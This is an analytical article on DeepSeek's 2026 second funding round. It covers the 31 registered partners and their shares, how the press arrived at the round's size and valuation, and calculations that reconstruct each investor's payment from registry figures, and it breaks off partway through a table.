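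A transcript of Liang's four-hour meeting with investors, which circulated as a PDF, also suggests this. In it, he tells them that the company has never been run to maximise commercial gain. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed the text, but the meeting probably took place, because 动察Beating reports that talks on the second round paused in July partly over leaked details of a closed investor meeting. If he did say this, the investors knew they were buying into a company that did not put profit first.

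Critics object that first-round investors have no say in decisions and cannot sell their stakes for five years. Shareholders without votes can usually sell when they dislike a decision. The venture data firm IT桔子, in *起跑线还没过呢，香槟就开了* (2026), called the conditions "overlord terms", a Chinese expression for one-sided contracts. It argued that professional investors had agreed to be passive partners because they regarded DeepSeek as an investment they had to own.

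IT桔子 also argues that passive partners usually expect returns of 8% to 12% a year, against 20% to 30% for venture funds. That comparison is weak because the lower figure describes investors in ordinary funds. A partner in the platform owns part of a single company and will gain or lose about as much as a direct shareholder would, but gives up the ability to respond if things go wrong.

Liang's stake addresses part of the objection, because he holds roughly two thirds of the economic ownership and would lose far more than anyone else if DeepSeek failed. But his aims may differ from the investors'. If he chose openness over profit, outside investors would bear about a quarter of the cost and could not vote on the choice. The protection is also temporary. 舒书 warns that when the lock-up ends, investors may sell just as employees become free to cash in their options and leave.

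杨 learned that a state-owned investor stayed out of the second round because its own rules did not allow it to enter such a holding structure. Guantao's lawyers write that state investors in particular often want a role in the partnerships they join, because they have to satisfy internal risk controls and want to supervise both the manager and the use of the money. China Mobile and China Telecom both invested through the platform, so not every state investor objected to it. 杨 does not name the investor that stayed out or say whether it asked to buy shares directly, as the national AI fund had done.

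## The 31 partners and the investors behind them

杨 and 智东西 each published the platform's full partner list on 19 November, and their percentages agree. Both gave exact shares for 30 of the 31 partners, but only "over 3.3%" for a fund of the chip investor Shixi Capital. Subtracting the other shares from 100% leaves about 3.348%. Four other investment firms hold 3.3479% each, so Shixi's fund very probably holds the same.

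| Kind | Group | Registered partner | Share of the platform (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet | Tencent | Shanghai Hengxiu | 9.5653 |
| Internet | Meituan (food delivery) | Meituan Longzhu | 2.8696 |
| Internet | NetEase (games) | Hangzhou Leihuo Wanxiang | 2.3913 |
| Internet | Ctrip (travel) | Shanghai Kehui | 1.4348 |
| Internet | Xiaohongshu (social media) | Xingyin Information Technology | 0.9565 |
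| Telecom | China Mobile | China Mobile Investment Holdings | 7.6522 |
| Telecom | China Telecom | China Telecom | 2.8696 |
| Chips and hardware | CATL (batteries) | Xiamen Shidai Yiyuan | 4.9198 |
| Chips and hardware | CATL | Xiamen Shidai Shenyuan | 4.4410 |
| Chips and hardware | CATL | Fujian Shidai Zeyuan | 0.2045 |
| Chips and hardware | vivo (phones) | vivo Mobile Communication | 2.8696 |
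| Chips and hardware | Midea (appliances) | Midea Investment | 2.8696 |
| Chips and hardware | Luxshare (electronics assembly) | Lizhen Precision (Kunshan) | 2.7739 |
| Chips and hardware | GigaDevice (memory chips) | GigaDevice | 1.4348 |
| Chips and hardware | Geely (cars) | Zhejiang Geely Industrial Investment | 0.9565 |
| State-linked finance | CITIC Securities | CITIC Securities Investment | 7.6522 |
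| State-linked finance | China Life (insurance) | Qingdao Chengxin Zhida | 4.7826 |
| State-linked finance | CICC (investment bank) | CICC Hegang (Hebei) fund | 1.4348 |
| State-linked finance | CICC | CICC Pucheng Investment | 0.4783 |
| Private investment firm | Monolith | Tianjin Lisi Xingshen | 7.1740 |
| Private investment firm | CPE Yuanfeng | Hangzhou Yuanfeng Panrui | 3.3479 |
| Private investment firm | Loyal Valley Capital | Ningbo Zhixing Yueheng | 3.3479 |
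| Private investment firm | Boyu Capital | Boyu Xiaohe | 3.3479 |
| Private investment firm | Shixiang | Shixiang Shangshi (Tianjin) | 3.3479 |
| Private investment firm | Shixi Capital | Hangzhou Shixi Zhaoyi No. 1 | about 3.348 |
| Private investment firm | IDG Capital | Tianjin Yuncheng | 3.3236 |
| Private investment firm | Gaorong Capital | Tianjin Gaorong Changying | 2.8696 |
| Private investment firm | Legend Capital | Hangzhou Junlian Jiatu | 2.8696 |
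| Private investment firm | China Fortune-Tech | Jiaxing Juyuan Yaohui | 1.5974 |
| Private investment firm | Hengdian Capital | Hengdian Baihui | 1.4348 |
| Private investment firm | Hongzhuo Capital | Jiaxing Hongzhuo Keqing | 1.4348 |

The investment firms hold 37.4% of the platform, the chip and hardware makers 20.5%, the internet companies 17.2%, state-linked finance 14.3% and the telecom operators 10.5%. Shixi Capital and China Fortune-Tech could also be grouped with the chip and hardware makers, because both specialise in the chip industry and have ties to chipmakers.

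Of the 31 partners' stakes, 25 are whole multiples of the smallest CICC stake, 0.4783%, allowing for rounding. Tencent's entity has 20 of these units, China Mobile and CITIC Securities 16 each, Monolith 15 and GigaDevice three. The investors evidently bought in round sums.

### Matching registered names to groups

Some partners are easy to recognise. China Telecom and GigaDevice invested under their own names, and Midea Investment is named after its parent. Recognising the others requires tracing their ownership up to a familiar name.

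The name Shanghai Hengxiu Business Management doesn't suggest a link to Tencent. 杨 describes it as a Tencent company and 智东西 calls it an affiliate, but neither published the chain of shareholders. The size of its stake supports the match. 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026), which relays The Information's 30 October list of investors, reports that Tencent invested exactly as much as CATL and its chairman together, and that nobody else invested more. In the registry, Shanghai Hengxiu's share equals that of the three CATL-linked funds to the fourth decimal, and no other partner's share is close. The match is safe, but it is unclear whether Tencent owns the company through shares or controls it by contract.

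That distinction matters because many Chinese internet groups with foreign investors control some of their domestic companies through contracts with the shareholders on paper, so tracing ownership can end at an individual's name. 刘 says Ctrip controls Shanghai Kehui through this kind of contract. 杨 places Lizhen Precision in the "Luxshare system", an even vaguer description that could mean a subsidiary or a sister company.

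The CATL funds all have "Shidai" in their names, as CATL does in Chinese (Ningde Shidai). Two notices that CATL published as a listed company on 15 September are better evidence of the link to CATL. 智通财经's *宁德时代(03750)附属拟参与投资厦门时代怡远创业投资基金合伙企业(有限合伙)* (2026) summarises the first. A wholly owned CATL subsidiary committed 1.12 billion yuan to Xiamen Shidai Yiyuan for 19.4175% of the fund. The other limited partner in the notice is Xiamen Ruiting, the holding company of CATL's chairman, Zeng Yuqun.

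The second notice, CATL's *关于参与投资厦门时代深远创业投资基金* (2026), covers the fund Xiamen Shidai Shenyuan. A CATL affiliate committed 500 million yuan, or 10.2041% of the fund. The data centre company Runze and a subsidiary of the mining group Zijin each committed twice as much. CATL also owns 45% of the fund's manager, Xiamen Puquan, but only as a limited partner. The manager's general partner is an individual, Hu Dianjun.

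CATL's own interest is therefore much smaller than the headlines suggest. If each fund divides its holding in proportion to its partners' commitments, CATL's share through the two funds is about 1.4% of the platform, roughly the same as GigaDevice's. The third fund holds 0.2045%, so it could add little. Zeng's interest may be larger than his company's. If Xiamen Ruiting supplied the rest of the Yiyuan fund's money, as the signatures on the fund's partnership agreement suggest, it accounts for almost 4% of the platform.

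When a partner is a fund managed by an investment firm, the press generally links it to that firm. The firm decides where the fund invests, but most of the money usually comes from other investors.

### How many investors there are

The 31 partners belong to 28 groups, because CATL has three of them and CICC has two. Some reports treat GigaDevice and Shixi Capital as one group, which reduces the count to 27. The National AI Industry Investment Fund is not a partner because it bought its shares directly, but including it brings the total to 29 or 28. The registry is therefore consistent with The Information's October report of "nearly 30" investors.

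The number of investors is far larger if it includes the people and companies whose money is in the funds. Monolith's fund is the best documented. 杨 found 13 listed companies among its backers, including the question-and-answer site Zhihu, the video site Bilibili, the drinks chain Mixue, Zijin Mining, the chip designer MetaX and the games company Perfect World. 细水长流账 (2026), in *连卖奶茶的蜜雪都投DeepSeek，AI融资份额这么抢手的吗？*, counts 40 backers and says the fund grew from 2.64 billion yuan in September to 7.52 billion. That column is self-published, but 大河财立方's *知乎间接投资DeepSeek* (2026) also gives the 7.52 billion figure.

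Zhihu itself confirmed the link in a notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 November, saying that the fund had invested in DeepSeek through an intermediate vehicle and obtained a "low single-digit" percentage of the company. 格隆汇's *知乎-W(02390.HK)通过基金间接投资DeepSeek* (2026) adds that Zhihu holds less than 30% of the fund. The registry figures put the fund's stake more precisely at 1.24% of DeepSeek (7.1740% of the platform's 17.265%).

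Indirect backers can have as much at stake as direct partners. Mixue committed 500 million yuan to Monolith's fund, according to 细水长流账, which would be 6.6% of the fund. That would equal 0.48% of the platform, the same as CICC Pucheng's share, and about 0.08% of DeepSeek before the fund's fees. Zijin's commitment to the Shenyuan fund gives it about 0.9% of the platform, nearly as much as Geely or Xiaohongshu. Zijin also invested in Monolith's fund, so adding up the backers of every fund would count some investors twice.

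细水长流账 also lists the cosmetics maker Proya, the liquor producer Yanghe and Zhong Shanshan, the founder of the bottled-water company Nongfu Spring, among DeepSeek's indirect shareholders. The column does not identify the funds they used or the amounts they invested. The platform's registration lists only direct partners, so their involvement needs to be confirmed with other evidence.

### CXMT and SMIC

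金融界's account of the October list names 22 companies and investment firms. Twenty appear in the registry under their own names or through a subsidiary or fund that the press links to them. The two that don't, CXMT and SMIC, are reputed to be China's largest chipmakers. CXMT makes memory chips, and SMIC manufactures chips for other companies.

SMIC appears through an affiliated partner, Jiaxing Juyuan Yaohui, which is a fund of China Fortune-Tech. 投中网's *朱一明做VC，给DeepSeek准备了50亿* (2026) describes SMIC as the company behind China Fortune-Tech. It is unknown how much of the fund's 1.5974% stake represents SMIC's own money.

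CXMT does not appear, although the October report named it together with its founder and chairman, Zhu Yiming. The nearest matches are GigaDevice, which Zhu also founded, and Shixi Capital's fund. GigaDevice is neither CXMT's parent nor its subsidiary. *“芯片大佬”朱一明大举减持兆易创新套现* (周, 2026) quotes GigaDevice's statement in May that it owned 1.80% of CXMT and could not significantly influence the company. Zhu himself owned only 2.65% of CXMT at the time.

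Shixi is connected to Zhu through GigaDevice, though its shareholder list does not show this. 投中网 found that a person named Zhu Zheng owned 46.15% of the firm and two partnerships owned the rest. *朱一明，投了梁文锋* (何, 2026) recounts that GigaDevice set up Shixi with an investment team in 2015. GigaDevice was the largest backer of two later Shixi funds, with 27.47% of one and 25.87% of the other. The name of the fund that invested in DeepSeek includes "Zhaoyi", GigaDevice's Chinese name.

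*DeepSeek上市进度加快，朱一明参与投资* (邹, 2026), an August report in the business magazine Caijing, cites two investors close to Shixi who said that Zhu was directing its investment in DeepSeek. Shixi planned to invest about 5 billion yuan, and GigaDevice had secured about 1.5 billion of that, or 30%. In the registry, GigaDevice's direct stake is 30% of the two partners' combined stake. GigaDevice seems to have kept the same allocation but taken it in its own name.

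The October report probably used CXMT's name for investments by Zhu's other companies. CXMT could still have invested in Shixi's fund or another one, and the platform's partner list would not show it. The state investment company of Hefei, where CXMT is based, is also missing from the list. 邹 reported in August that the Hefei company was in talks to invest, so it either dropped out or joined through a fund.

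### How DeepSeek chose its investors

First-round investors reportedly had priority in the second round, and the partner list supports this. Seven of the eight outside groups from the first round returned. Only JD.com is missing, and no report explains why.

The returning groups had priority, but newcomers received most of the platform, leaving the returning groups with 38.7%. The sizes of the returning groups' investments also changed relative to one another. CATL and its affiliates invested half as much as Tencent in the first round and the same amount in the second. Monolith's investment rose from 30% of Tencent's to 75%, while NetEase's fell from 30% to 25%.

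DeepSeek also wanted investors that could help its business. Participants told 邹 that Liang preferred industrial companies this time, especially large ones that could contribute along the supply chain. When a manager at a state-owned fund asked to join, the intermediary told him to write a paragraph on how his institution could help DeepSeek. 刘 lists what the industrial investors might offer: the telecom operators have cloud services and business customers, phone and appliance makers control the devices people use AI on, and chip investors have links to suppliers of computing hardware. According to 杨's sources, some of the internet companies will work with DeepSeek, but neither side has published an agreement.

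The preference for industrial investors shows more clearly in their variety than in their share of the money. Tencent, CATL, NetEase and JD.com reportedly supplied about two thirds of the outside money in the first round in June, which contradicts 红星资本局's description of that round as dominated by financial investors. Internet, telecom and hardware groups hold 48% of the second platform, or 53% if Shixi and China Fortune-Tech are included. The second round brought in telecom operators, phone makers and a carmaker, but it also gave financial investors a larger share.

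投中网 mentions a minimum of 5 billion yuan for investing directly. If DeepSeek set this minimum, it did not keep to it. In October, The Information reported amounts of between 1 and 3 billion yuan each for vivo, Meituan, Midea, Luxshare, Geely, Ctrip and Xiaohongshu, and all seven groups have a direct partner in the platform. DeepSeek may have lowered the minimum as the round grew, or applied it only to some investors.

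DeepSeek vetted the backers of each fund and rejected at least one. In the first round, according to 投资界's *就等梁文锋敲钟了* (2026), one well-known investment firm had only one day to prove it could pay for a 2-billion-yuan allocation, and missed out.

Some investors turned the second round down themselves. 杨 heard from prospective backers who decided to wait after factoring taxes and other costs into their expected returns. Others joined partly to support Chinese AI models. 邹 found second-round investors more concerned than first-round investors about how they would eventually sell their stakes. The lock-up under negotiation in August may have been three years instead of five, and first-round investors were seeking changes to their own terms. Those talks are another reason to doubt that the five-year lock-up applies to the second round.

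CITIC Securities' investment arm holds 7.6522% of the platform, or about 1.3% of DeepSeek, and CITIC Securities is also reportedly preparing DeepSeek's stock market listing. Reuters reported the appointment in September, before the round closed, but DeepSeek has not confirmed it. A broker that sponsors a listing in China has to check the company's prospectus and vouch for it, and here the broker's own group would profit from a high share price. Chinese brokers often invest in companies they later bring to market, but the overlap is still a conflict of interest that buyers of the shares would need to know about.

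## How the press arrived at the round's size and valuation

The registry gives the investors' shares but not what they paid, so every published figure for the second round's size or valuation comes from elsewhere. Bloomberg, The Information and the Chinese business magazine Caijing did most of the original reporting, without naming their sources. The table shows what each reported and when.

| Date in 2026 | Outlet | Amount (billion yuan) | Pre-money valuation (billion yuan) |
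| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 July | The Information | 50 | – |
| By 25 July | Bloomberg | at least 10 | at least 480 |
| 4 August | Caijing | 50 | about 500 |
| 6 October | Bloomberg | at least 80 | – |
| 22 October | Bloomberg | about 100 | 500 |
| 30 October | The Information | 105.5 | – |

### July and August: a target, a pause and a restart

On 14 July, The Information put the second round at 50 billion yuan in an article about DeepSeek's annualised revenue, which was then approaching $500 million. Later that month, Bloomberg reported a minimum of one-fifth that amount. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026), a Bloomberg story that Fortune carried on 25 July, reported that the final amount could be higher depending on how many investors signed, so both reports could be right.

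Fan and Li's main news was that DeepSeek had suspended the round. Investors who had expected to sign agreements within days learned by word of mouth that they would not. People familiar with the matter said Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors during the first round. In a viral transcript, he appeared to discuss DeepSeek's reliance on Nvidia chips and China's lag behind the United States in AI. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to its questions.

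On 4 August Caijing reported that the paused round had resumed, with a target of 50 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of around 500 billion, and that investors would sign late in the month. Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion* repeated the story a day later and said the restart came "about a month" after the suspension. By the article's own dates, the pause lasted less than three weeks, because the talks had only begun in mid-July. In the registry, the platform dates from 21 August, which is consistent with Caijing's timetable.

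Caijing's report is also the earliest known source for the 500 billion figure, which later articles usually credit to Bloomberg. The amount DeepSeek wanted to raise then doubled, while the price stayed the same. 动察Beating reports that some investors from the July talks never heard that the round had restarted.

DeepSeek said nothing in public. But in August and September, funds run by Monolith, Shixiang, Loyal Valley Capital and Shixi were raising money, and the listed companies that joined them had to announce it. 动察Beating lists commitments of 1.5 billion yuan from Zhihu, 500 million from the camera maker Dahua and 50 million from Zhongwang, which makes furniture fabrics. The announcements showed that investment firms known to be close to the deal were collecting a lot of money, but not how much of it would go to DeepSeek.

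### October: from 80 billion to 105.5 billion

Bloomberg reported on 6 October that DeepSeek was close to securing at least 80 billion yuan. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026) summarises the story, which also said the total could approach 100 billion yuan, based on signed term sheets. A term sheet sets out the main conditions of an investment before the final contract, so the amount could still change. DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, which came during a public holiday.

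Some later accounts treat 80 billion as a target. For example, China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) says DeepSeek raised its target from 50 billion to 80 billion and then to about 100 billion. In TechNode's summary, 80 billion was the amount investors had nearly committed by early October, and the only target was the original 50 billion.

On 22 October Bloomberg reported that the round had reached about 100 billion yuan. According to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports DeepSeek Round at 100 Billion Yuan, About Twice June Raise* (2026), Reuters could not immediately verify this, and DeepSeek's news page had no announcement. Later that day Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek was finalising a round of about 100 billion yuan, according to China Daily.

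Several newsrooms had the story at once. The Wall Street Journal reported that Tencent and CATL had taken part, and The Information put the round at about $15 billion. The Information called the round complete, as did 动察Beating in its account of Bloomberg's story, but Reuters' sources expected it to close in the coming days and said the terms could still change.

The figure of 105.5 billion yuan comes from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, published on 30 October after the site obtained details of the round. It is probably a more exact figure for the round Bloomberg had described, rather than a sign that DeepSeek raised another 5.5 billion in eight days. The figure also seems to have been in yuan from the start, because the individual investments that 智东西 relays from the article are round sums in yuan, such as 10 billion from Tencent, 7.5 billion from Monolith and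 3.5 billion from Boyu Capital.

One of those sums has support from outside the leak. On 22 October the games company Perfect World, which had invested in Monolith's fund, announced that the fund had finished raising money at 7.52 billion yuan. The fund also had to cover its costs, so 7.5 billion is about the most it could have invested. The match doesn't prove the total, but The Information's source evidently had good figures for at least one large investor.

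#### Why the round doubled

Bloomberg attributed the larger round to investor demand, and DeepSeek's business gave investors a reason to want a larger stake. Liang told investors at a meeting that annualised revenue was $1 billion, a figure The Information reported on 24 September, and that higher prices had not driven customers away.

According to The Information's October article, DeepSeek wanted the money because servers were getting more expensive and it wanted reserves in case an AI bubble burst. During the four months of fundraising, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million. Shares in DeepSeek's listed rivals MiniMax and Zhipu had already fallen sharply, partly because early investors became free to sell.

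The rise of about 27% in chip prices cannot fully explain why DeepSeek would need twice as much money. The wish for reserves is a more convincing reason. DeepSeek had a fixed pre-money valuation and more willing investors than it needed, so it could double its reserves without lowering its share price, though existing owners would hold a smaller part of the company.

### Where the 615.5 billion valuation began

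The most widely repeated valuation, 615.5 billion yuan, appeared on 30 October within hours of The Information's article, but probably did not come from it. The Information's headline and summary give only the size of the round. 智东西 published a long Chinese account with two of The Information's charts and many of the individual amounts, but no valuation. DoNews and 财经网's *梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) relayed the story the same afternoon, also without one. A valuation above 600 billion yuan was obvious headline material, so at least one of the three would probably have reported it if it had been in the article.

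The figure's earliest known appearance is in an item by the technology site IT之家, which 金融界 reprinted at 15:48. It is in the headline and again near the end, in a paragraph that opens by citing The Information on the first round and the changing target. The paragraph then gives 105.5 billion as a more specific figure, along with a valuation that had "broken through" 615.5 billion. A reader could take the whole paragraph as The Information's reporting, or the last remark as IT之家's own. Either way, "broken through" is odd wording, since people usually say that of a valuation passing a round number.

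Three hours later, 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* (2026) attributed the amount raised to foreign media reports that cited informed people, and wrote that DeepSeek's valuation had "therefore" reached 615.5 billion. The word "therefore" makes the valuation sound calculated.

钛媒体 is a weak source for what The Information published, because it misread other figures from the same report, mixing percentages for one round with percentages for both. It gives state investors 27% of the second round, technology companies 41.9% and venture capital 26.5%, which leaves almost 5% unexplained. 智东西 makes clear that the technology companies' 42% refers to both rounds together, in which state investors had about 19%. Liang's reported 20 billion yuan was another 12.8% of the two rounds' combined 156.5 billion. Using 19% for state investors and adding Liang's 12.8% brings the total to about 100%.

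The 615.5 billion yuan figure does not appear to come from converting a reported dollar valuation, though conversion can produce figures that exact. IT之家, for example, converted The Information's earlier "about $15 billion" to 100.153 billion yuan in its item. At that exchange rate, 615.5 billion yuan is $92.2 billion, and no known report valued DeepSeek at that amount. Even $92 billion would convert to 614.3 billion yuan.

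Simple addition comes closer. The reported pre-money valuation of 500 billion plus 105.5 billion of new money should give 605.5 billion. The published figure is exactly 10 billion higher. There are at least three ways this could have happened:

- Someone mistyped 6055 as 6155. (Chinese reports count in units of 100 million yuan, so these are the digits a journalist would have written.)
- The final pre-money valuation was 510 billion, and reports of 500 billion had rounded it.
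- Someone added the wrong number. The first round raised 51 billion yuan, which is 510 in Chinese units, and that number stands in the same paragraph of IT之家's item. Reading it as 510 billion and adding 105.5 billion gives 615.5 billion.

The third is a guess based on a coincidence of digits. Nobody reported a pre-money valuation of 510 billion, though that would be the most innocent explanation, and the registered shares fit 605.5 billion better, as the next section's calculations show. The 510 billion figure most likely came from a mistake in a Chinese relay of The Information's article that other outlets then copied.

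### What the November articles did with the figures

The registry change gave journalists official names and percentages on 19 November, which they reported alongside the October figures. Several headlines, including those of STAR Market Daily and IT之家, called the round *qianyi* (千亿), or "100 billion". The word is loose enough to cover both Bloomberg's and The Information's figures, but it made the amount look like part of the filing. National Business Daily kept its headline to what the registry could support, announcing that the round had been completed and asking who the 31 investors were.

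刘's article for Yicai separates registry data from press reports most clearly. 刘 takes the names and shares from Qichacha, writes that the registry change does not specify the round's size, and credits both 105.5 billion and 615.5 billion to earlier media reports. STAR Market Daily's 杨 adds the most reporting beyond the registry, with accounts from people who joined the round or tried to.

The next day, Yicai Global published an English version that was less careful about the valuation. It still attributes the amount raised to earlier reports, but right after the increase in registered capital it states, without attribution, that DeepSeek's post-money valuation "reached about CNY615.5 billion". A reader could easily conclude that this figure came from the registry, but it had appeared three weeks earlier, and its origin is uncertain.

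红星资本局 reports that Securities Times and other media, citing people who knew the deal, put the amount raised at 100 to 105.5 billion yuan and the post-money valuation at about 615.5 billion. This would be the best evidence for the valuation if it came from participants, but the newspaper is probably not an independent source. The two ends of the range match Bloomberg's figure of 22 October and The Information's of 30 October, whereas someone involved in the deal would be more likely to know a single total. 红星资本局 adds that DeepSeek had not confirmed the size or the valuation.

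| Article | Where the registry details came from | Who it credits for 615.5 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 刘, 19 November | Qichacha | Earlier media reports |
| 红星资本局, 19 November | Registry records | People who knew the deal, via Securities Times and others |
| Yicai Global, 20 November | Qichacha | Nobody |

#### No published calculation

No outlet appears to have checked these figures against the filings, although doing so takes only a few divisions. 刘 herself and others in the press did a similar calculation in July, working out the first-round valuation from the notices of Korrun and By-Health.

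That July article also mentions a third company, the medical device maker Andon Health, which had put 750 million yuan into Shixiang's fund for about 0.21% of DeepSeek. Liu thought Andon's notice was not enough to calculate a valuation because it did not include the amount actually paid in. If the full 750 million yuan went into the shares, the implied valuation is about 357 billion yuan, which is close to the 351 billion from Korrun's notice, given the rough rounding of the stake.

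November's filings were harder to use because a journalist would have had to combine their percentages with leaked amounts, and the result could be no more reliable than the leak. No listed company had published both its payment and its exact stake for the second round, as Korrun had for the first, and Zhihu's notice was too vague to help. Even so, a calculation from Tencent's reported payment would have raised doubts about the 615.5 billion figure on the first day.

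### The 607.8 billion figure

On 24 November, the Hong Kong Economic Journal reported a different valuation. Its item, republished by now財經 as *AI丨DeepSeek最新估值或達6078億元人民幣*, cites mainland media for the registry change and unspecified "market sources" for the figures of 105.5 billion yuan raised and a post-money valuation of 607.8 billion yuan. No earlier source for that valuation is known.

The item also names CXMT among the new partners, although the chipmaker is not in the registry, and prints a garbled name that probably stands for SMIC. The item, or the mainland article behind it, seems to be based partly on the October list of investors.

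Subtracting the new money from 607.8 billion yuan leaves 502.3 billion, which nobody has reported as a pre-money valuation. A conversion into dollars and back better explains the 607.8 billion figure. At the late-October exchange rate, 605.5 billion yuan is $90.7 billion, which a journalist would round to $91 billion. Converting $91 billion back gives 607.6 billion yuan, or 607.8 billion at a very slightly different rate. This is only a reconstruction, and it depends on a report of $91 billion that has not been found.

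Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports a $15.9 billion round at a $90 billion valuation, citing the funding database Crunchbase. That valuation is nearer to 605.5 billion yuan than to 615.5 billion, but it is rounded, and Sacra does not explain how Crunchbase obtained it.

### What the filings added to the reporting

刘 wrote that people in the industry saw the registry change as important corroboration of the second round. The filings do support the investors' names and the relative sizes of their stakes, which largely match the leak, but they don't corroborate the amounts in yuan. If every investor had paid half of what the press reported, the filings could have shown the same partners, percentages and registered capital.

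## Calculating the round from the registered shares

The November filings show every investor's share and the size of the capital increase, so one payment reported elsewhere is enough to calculate the size of the round and the company's valuation. If Tencent paid the reported 10 billion yuan, the round raised 105.5 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of 500 billion and a post-money valuation of 605.5 billion. No source has published this calculation, so all the steps are shown below.

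### Why 3.44 billion yuan is not the round's size

The largest amount in the filings is 3,438,979,000 yuan, the total that the platform's 32 partners have subscribed. This is too small to be the size of the round, although 川观新闻 calls it a large capital increase. If the investors had paid only that much for 17.265% of DeepSeek, the whole company would be worth 19.9 billion yuan, less than a seventeenth of its first-round valuation.

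The contributions make more sense as a count of shares, with each 1,000 yuan in the platform representing one yuan of DeepSeek's registered capital. 钛媒体 reports that Tencent contributed 328,949,000 yuan, which on this reading corresponds to 328,949 yuan of registered capital, regardless of what Tencent paid for it.

### Setting the scale with Tencent's payment

The outside number comes from the press. 郑, citing 21st Century Business Herald, puts Tencent's second-round payment at 10 billion yuan, as did The Information in October. The calculation has three steps:

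1. Tencent holds 9.5653% of the platform. If that cost 10 billion yuan, the whole platform cost 10 / 0.095653 = 104.5 billion.
2. The platform subscribed 3,438,974 yuan of DeepSeek's registered capital. Dividing 104.5 billion by this amount gives a price of about 30,400 yuan for each yuan of registered capital.
3. Multiplying that price by the other amounts of registered capital gives the size of the round and both valuations.

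| Part of the registered capital | Amount (yuan) | Value at about 30,400 yuan each (billion yuan) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subscribed by the platform | 3,438,974 | 104.5 |
| Subscribed by the National AI Industry Investment Fund | 32,237 | 0.98 |
| Whole increase (size of the round) | 3,471,211 | 105.5 |
| Before the increase (pre-money valuation) | 16,447,496 | 500.0 |
| After the increase (post-money valuation) | 19,918,707 | 605.5 |

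Tencent's payment was the only press figure used in the calculation, yet the results match two others: The Information's 105.5 billion for the round and the 500 billion pre-money valuation that Caijing and Bloomberg reported. Those two figures also match the registry without Tencent's payment, since 105.5 divided by 500 is 21.1%, the percentage by which the registered capital rose. The press had published both before outsiders could see the capital increase.

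#### How exact the result is

The press probably rounded Tencent's payment. Any amount from 9.95 to 10.05 billion yuan could have been reported as 10 billion, and that range alone would allow a post-money valuation between 602.5 and 608.6 billion yuan.

Tencent's registered contribution is 328,949 yuan, and 2% of the 16,447,496 yuan registered before the round is 328,949.92 yuan. Tencent therefore paid 2% of the pre-money valuation. The other three contributions that 钛媒体 reports follow the same pattern. Midea and vivo each have 98,684 yuan, and 0.6% of the old capital is 98,684.98 yuan. Luxshare has 95,395 yuan, and 0.58% is 95,395.48 yuan. DeepSeek seems to have calculated each investor's share from its payment and the pre-money valuation, then dropped the fraction of a yuan.

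At a pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan, these four investors paid 10, 3, 3 and 2.9 billion. At 510 billion, they would have paid 10.2, 3.06, 3.06 and 2.958 billion, which are strange sums for four separate companies to choose. Doubling or halving the valuation would leave the payments about as round, so this argument rules out nearby valuations but cannot determine the scale by itself.

When Reuters did a similar calculation for the first round in July, it cautioned that the filings did not specify whether the investors had bought new shares, existing shares or shares with different rights. In November the shares were new, because the registered capital rose by exactly the amount that the platform and the state fund subscribed, but it is still unclear whether they carry different rights. The 605.5 billion figure applies the new investors' price to every share in DeepSeek, including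 Liang's. If the new investors also received valuable promises, such as a right to sell their shares back, part of their money paid for those promises and the company is worth somewhat less.

### What the state fund paid

At a pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan, a payment of 0.98 billion yuan buys 32,237.09 yuan of registered capital. This matches, to the nearest yuan, the state fund's new subscription, and the fund also reportedly paid 0.98 billion in the first round. The Information probably rounded when it reported 1 billion for each round, since that amount would have bought 32,894 yuan of registered capital.

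If the fund paid 0.98 billion, it got shares with voting rights at the same price the platform's investors paid for shares without them. If it paid a full 1 billion, it paid about 2% more for the voting rights.

### The partners' payments

At the same price, every partner's share converts into a payment.

| Calculated payment (billion yuan) | Partners |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | Tencent; the three CATL-linked funds together |
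| 8 | China Mobile; CITIC Securities |
| 7.5 | Monolith |
| 5 | China Life |
| 3.5 | CPE Yuanfeng; Loyal Valley Capital; Boyu Capital; Shixiang; Shixi Capital |
| 3.47 | IDG Capital |
| 3 | Meituan; China Telecom; vivo; Midea; Gaorong Capital; Legend Capital |
| 2.9 | Luxshare |
| 2.5 | NetEase |
| 2 | CICC's two partners together |
| 1.67 | China Fortune-Tech |
| 1.5 | Ctrip; GigaDevice; Hengdian Capital; Hongzhuo Capital |
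| 1 | Xiaohongshu; Geely |

The payments add up to 104.54 billion yuan, and the state fund's 0.98 billion brings the total to 105.52 billion. The CATL-linked funds paid 5.14, 4.64 and 0.21 billion. Only their sum, about 10 billion, is a round number, which suggests that CATL's side agreed on a total first and then divided it among the funds.

The calculated amounts fit The Information's October figures for Monolith and Boyu, and its range of 1 to 3 billion yuan for companies such as vivo and Meituan. DoNews cites the same article for a second range, 2 to 8 billion yuan for each state-backed institution. The calculated amounts span both ranges in full if CICC's two partners are counted as one institution.

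### Reproducing the reported state share

The Information also reported that state investors supplied about 27% of the second round. The obvious ones are China Mobile, China Telecom, CITIC Securities, CICC and China Life, which together paid 26 billion yuan, and the national AI fund, which paid 0.98 billion. These six supplied 25.6%, so the article must have counted at least one more partner as a state investor. Adding China Fortune-Tech, which has ties to the chipmaker SMIC, would bring the share to 27.2%, while adding an investor that paid 1.5 billion instead would bring it to 27.0%.

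Two other percentages from the article help to decide between them. 钛媒体 gives 41.9% for technology companies and 26.5% for venture capital, and these shares refer to both rounds combined. The calculated payments reproduce them under the following classification:

- **Technology companies** are the internet and hardware groups, Shixi Capital and China Fortune-Tech.
- **State investors** are the six institutions above and either Hengdian Capital or Hongzhuo Capital.
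- **Venture capital** is every other investment firm.

| Investors | First round (billion yuan) | Second round (billion yuan) | Calculated share of both | Reported share of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technology companies | 21.00 | 44.57 | 41.9% | 41.9% |
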